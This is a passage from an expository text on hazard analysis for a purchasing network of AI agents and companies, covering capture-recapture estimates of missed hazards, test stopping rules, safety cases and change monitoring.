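Two teams that list hazards separately can estimate how many both of them missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose that one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it found half of all the hazards too, its 30 imply a total of

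40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Between them the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, so about ten remain.

The estimate assumes that each team is equally likely to find a hazard whether or not the other team found it. This is seldom true, because both teams tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones. Suppose that the purchasing network really has 100 hazards, but 40 depend on details of the bank's software that neither team has seen. Of the other 60, the first team finds 40 and the second finds 30, with 20 on both lists as before. The estimate is still 60 hazards in total, which implies that the teams missed ten when they actually missed 50.

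The estimate can also be too high. If one team examines messages and the other examines commands, their lists may share only five hazards, and the same formula gives 240. So the teams should analyze the same scope without consulting each other. They also have to agree on when differently worded entries describe the same hazard.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, estimated the total number of risks in a London clinic service that monitors patients on blood-thinning drugs. Two teams of five, matched by profession, used different methods on the same day. One found 61 risks in two hours and the other found 72 in six. Each list contained fewer than half of the risks on the other. Counting partial matches as halves, the researchers estimated a total of 190 risks, of which the two teams together had found roughly 110.

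Even 190 was probably too low, because both teams worked from the same diagram of the service, which left out everything beyond its direct control. Earlier investigations and staff interviews strongly suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations, but neither method could do much to identify those risks because the diagram excluded these transfers. Nearly all the hazards in the purchasing network cross organisational boundaries, so two teams that both work from the manufacturer's inventory could miss hazards for the same reason.

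The statistics do not show when this happens. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, applied capture-recapture to a related problem where the true answer was known. The method used several incomplete logs of an AI agent's actions to estimate how many actions had occurred. When a simulation dropped records at random, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. Theodoro then made the logs lose records a fifth more often for actions that one of the logs could never record. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, though it was hardly wider than before. An analyst should therefore keep looking if the method estimates that about ten hazards remain, but should never treat an estimate of zero as sufficient reason to stop.

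### Deciding when to stop testing

The manufacturer can also estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 500 simulated purchases produce nine kinds of failure and four of these occur only once, the chance that the next purchase will reveal a tenth kind is about 4/500, or 0.8%. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) reports trials of this method on invented populations of software defects, in which the average estimate was never below the true chance.

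A tester who checks the estimate after every run and stops once it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit that stays valid however often the tester looks, so testing can end when the limit falls below a level chosen in advance. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than simpler ones.

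The basic version assumes that the test tasks are independent samples of the work the agent will do after release. Random simulated purchases could meet this assumption if they resembled real ones, but the batches that the manufacturer's search generated from its worst cases would not, because the search picked them for being unusual. Li and colleagues have an extension for tests drawn from a different mix of tasks, but the tester has to know how that mix differs from the agent's work after release.

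Even if each purchase has only a 0.8% chance of revealing a new kind of failure, the next 1,000 purchases could reveal up to eight new kinds on average. The estimate also doesn't measure severity. A rare failure that empties the company's account counts the same as a rare misspelling, so a low estimate doesn't justify removing the limits on payments.

### How much the methods find

The most direct way to judge a hazard list is to compare it with what later goes wrong. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* recommends such studies, but notes that researchers often just compare methods with each other. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, came close by comparing hazard lists with incidents already reported at two hospitals. Teams there had listed what could go wrong when staff prescribed, gave and monitored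 two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents from the previous three years, 13 were of kinds on the lists. Seven of the nine missing from the lists were omitted doses.

An omitted dose is an ordinary hazard, and a team using guide words would have had to consider it, since "omission" is one of the standard 13. The incident reports were incomplete too, and 22 is a small number, so the 59% coverage is only a rough indication. The result is still a good reason to test a hazard list against records before relying on it. The manufacturer could take its last 20 duplicate orders, disputed invoices and wasted lorry journeys and count how many the worksheets had anticipated.

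Shebl and colleagues also criticise the common practice of scoring each hazard from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then ranking hazards by the product of the three scores. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do scores of 8, 3 and 8, but raising the severity by one point adds 64 in the first case and only 24 in the second. The products have no clear meaning because each score shows only the order of hazards, not how far apart they are. It is safer for a team with a long list to rank hazards by estimated cost where it can, and otherwise to keep the three scores separate.

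Comparisons between methods suggest that using more than one is worthwhile. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, STPA was 12% more effective than failure mode and effects analysis but took 22 minutes longer, and it was 21% more effective than fault trees. However, *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* points out that STPA and failure mode and effects analysis concentrate on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes. For the purchasing network, spending a day on each of two methods is probably better than spending two days on one.

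A well-run analysis can still be useless if nothing it found could have changed anyone's mind. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance when none is warranted. They find it both in past accidents and in everyday safety work. For example, a manufacturer might commission a hazard worksheet a week before a fixed launch date. Managers may take ten hazards as proof that the analysis was thorough, or none as proof that the system is safe, so they feel more confident with either result and launch as planned.

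One precaution is to write down beforehand what result would delay the launch and who would make that decision. Another is to record how safe the managers think the network is before and after each analysis. If six analyses in a row change neither the design nor the managers' opinion, the network may be safe, but somebody should check whether those analyses could have found a problem.

### Changes that make a result out of date

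A hazard analysis describes the network as it stood when the team examined it. Redmond's procedure is quick to update when one system changes, but only if somebody tells the analyst about the change. In one of his examples, two copies of the same system receive the same message, but they interpret it differently because only one has been upgraded. Neither copy has failed.

Four kinds of change should make the purchasing network's analyst reopen the results:

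| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New member or connection | The carrier subscribes to the fuel prices | The inventory, and every group of systems that now depends on the same data |
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model behind its selling agent | Tests of how that agent responds, and any measurement of errors it shares with another agent |
| New tool | The buying agent gains the ability to cancel bookings | The list of losses, and the ways in which the new command could be unsafe |
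| New permission | The approval limit rises from €50,000 to €100,000 | Every hazard that the old limit kept small |

New permissions are the easiest changes to overlook because the software stays the same. With the higher limit, an order for €88,000 of wire would go through without the purchasing manager's approval even if the agent had valued it correctly.

European Union rules require an air traffic service provider to notify its regulator of a planned change to its equipment, procedures or staffing arrangements, and to assess the safety of the change before putting it into service. If the change affects other providers or airlines, the provider must assess it together with them. The regulator can choose to review the change, and the provider must then wait for approval.

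AI models change faster, and notice of a change often doesn't reach the people who need it. The large developers release new models several times a year. A customer can often keep using one version for a while, but the developer eventually withdraws it. The developer will normally warn the supplier, its customer, but has no reason to warn the manufacturer, which may be unable to find out which model the supplier uses. The supplier can also rewrite its agent's instructions at any time without involving the developer.

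Suppose each of the five owners changes something once every 30 days on average, at unrelated times. The network then changes about every six days, and a result has an even chance of being out of date within about four days. An analysis that takes three weeks would almost certainly be out of date before the team finished it.

A full analysis after every change is therefore impractical, but a small set of tests is affordable. Running the ten worst cases from its simulation 60 times each costs the manufacturer about €300, so it could repeat them whenever it changes its own agent. To check the supplier's agent, the manufacturer could agree on a test account with the supplier and send the same 20 requests every morning. A sudden difference in the replies would suggest an unannounced change. The manufacturer would first need a few weeks of replies to learn how much they usually vary.

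Some changes have no obvious beginning. In the purchasing network, the number of orders might double over a year, or the purchasing manager might gradually stop reading approval requests, and neither change would appear in a list of software updates. The analyst therefore also needs regular reviews, which the FAA had neglected on the helicopter route near Reagan National Airport.

### A safety case for the whole network

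A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use under stated conditions. Alexander, Despotou and Kelly titled a 2011 conference paper *The Need for SoS Safety Cases*. The reason to have one for the whole network is that the systems can cause harm together even if each owner has a sound case for its own system, as the hold on orders and the one-hour quotes can. The separate cases would miss that hazard because neither agent creates it alone.

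A useful case links each claim to whatever it depends on. One claim might be that the manufacturer never pays for wire on terms it hasn't accepted. The evidence would be the software that compares the current terms with the accepted ones, and the results of testing that software. The claim would also depend on the supplier's promise that restated terms hold for a day. If the supplier withdraws that promise, the analyst can immediately see which claim has lost its support, without reading several hundred rows of worksheets.

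Somebody also has to accept the remaining risk. In Redmond's military setting, the certifying authority and the system's operators accept it, but the purchasing network has no certifying authority. The manufacturer could write a case for its own purchases and ask the other owners to confirm the assumptions about their systems. This would be narrower than a case for the whole network, because it would leave out harm to the supplier or the carrier unless they joined in. People outside the network would still bear some of the risk without having agreed to it.

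A safety case can produce false assurance because its author looks for evidence that the system is safe. The manufacturer can ask someone who didn't write the case to try to refute it, and pay that person the same whether they succeed or fail. The case should also include unfavourable evidence, such as the estimated number of hazards both teams missed and the share of past incidents the worksheets did not cover.

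Sharing incidents would improve those estimates. The manufacturer and the supplier could each record duplicate orders and compare their lists as two teams would, using order numbers to match the entries exactly. Theodoro's live tests suggest also recording the final state. With that record, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of the 277 runs analysed, compared with only ten without it. For the purchasing network, the record would cover the stock of wire in the warehouse and the bank balance. A duplicate order that neither company logged would still show up as extra stock.

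The manufacturer needs to monitor continuously for new connections, because they can appear between reviews. It can keep a list of every service and agent that its buying agent may contact, block anything else, and have a person approve each addition. It can also compare its bank statement with its list of approved payees. These checks cover only the manufacturer's side of the network. If the selling agent starts passing orders to a new subcontractor's agent, the manufacturer's logs may not show it, so the contract has to require the supplier to report such changes.
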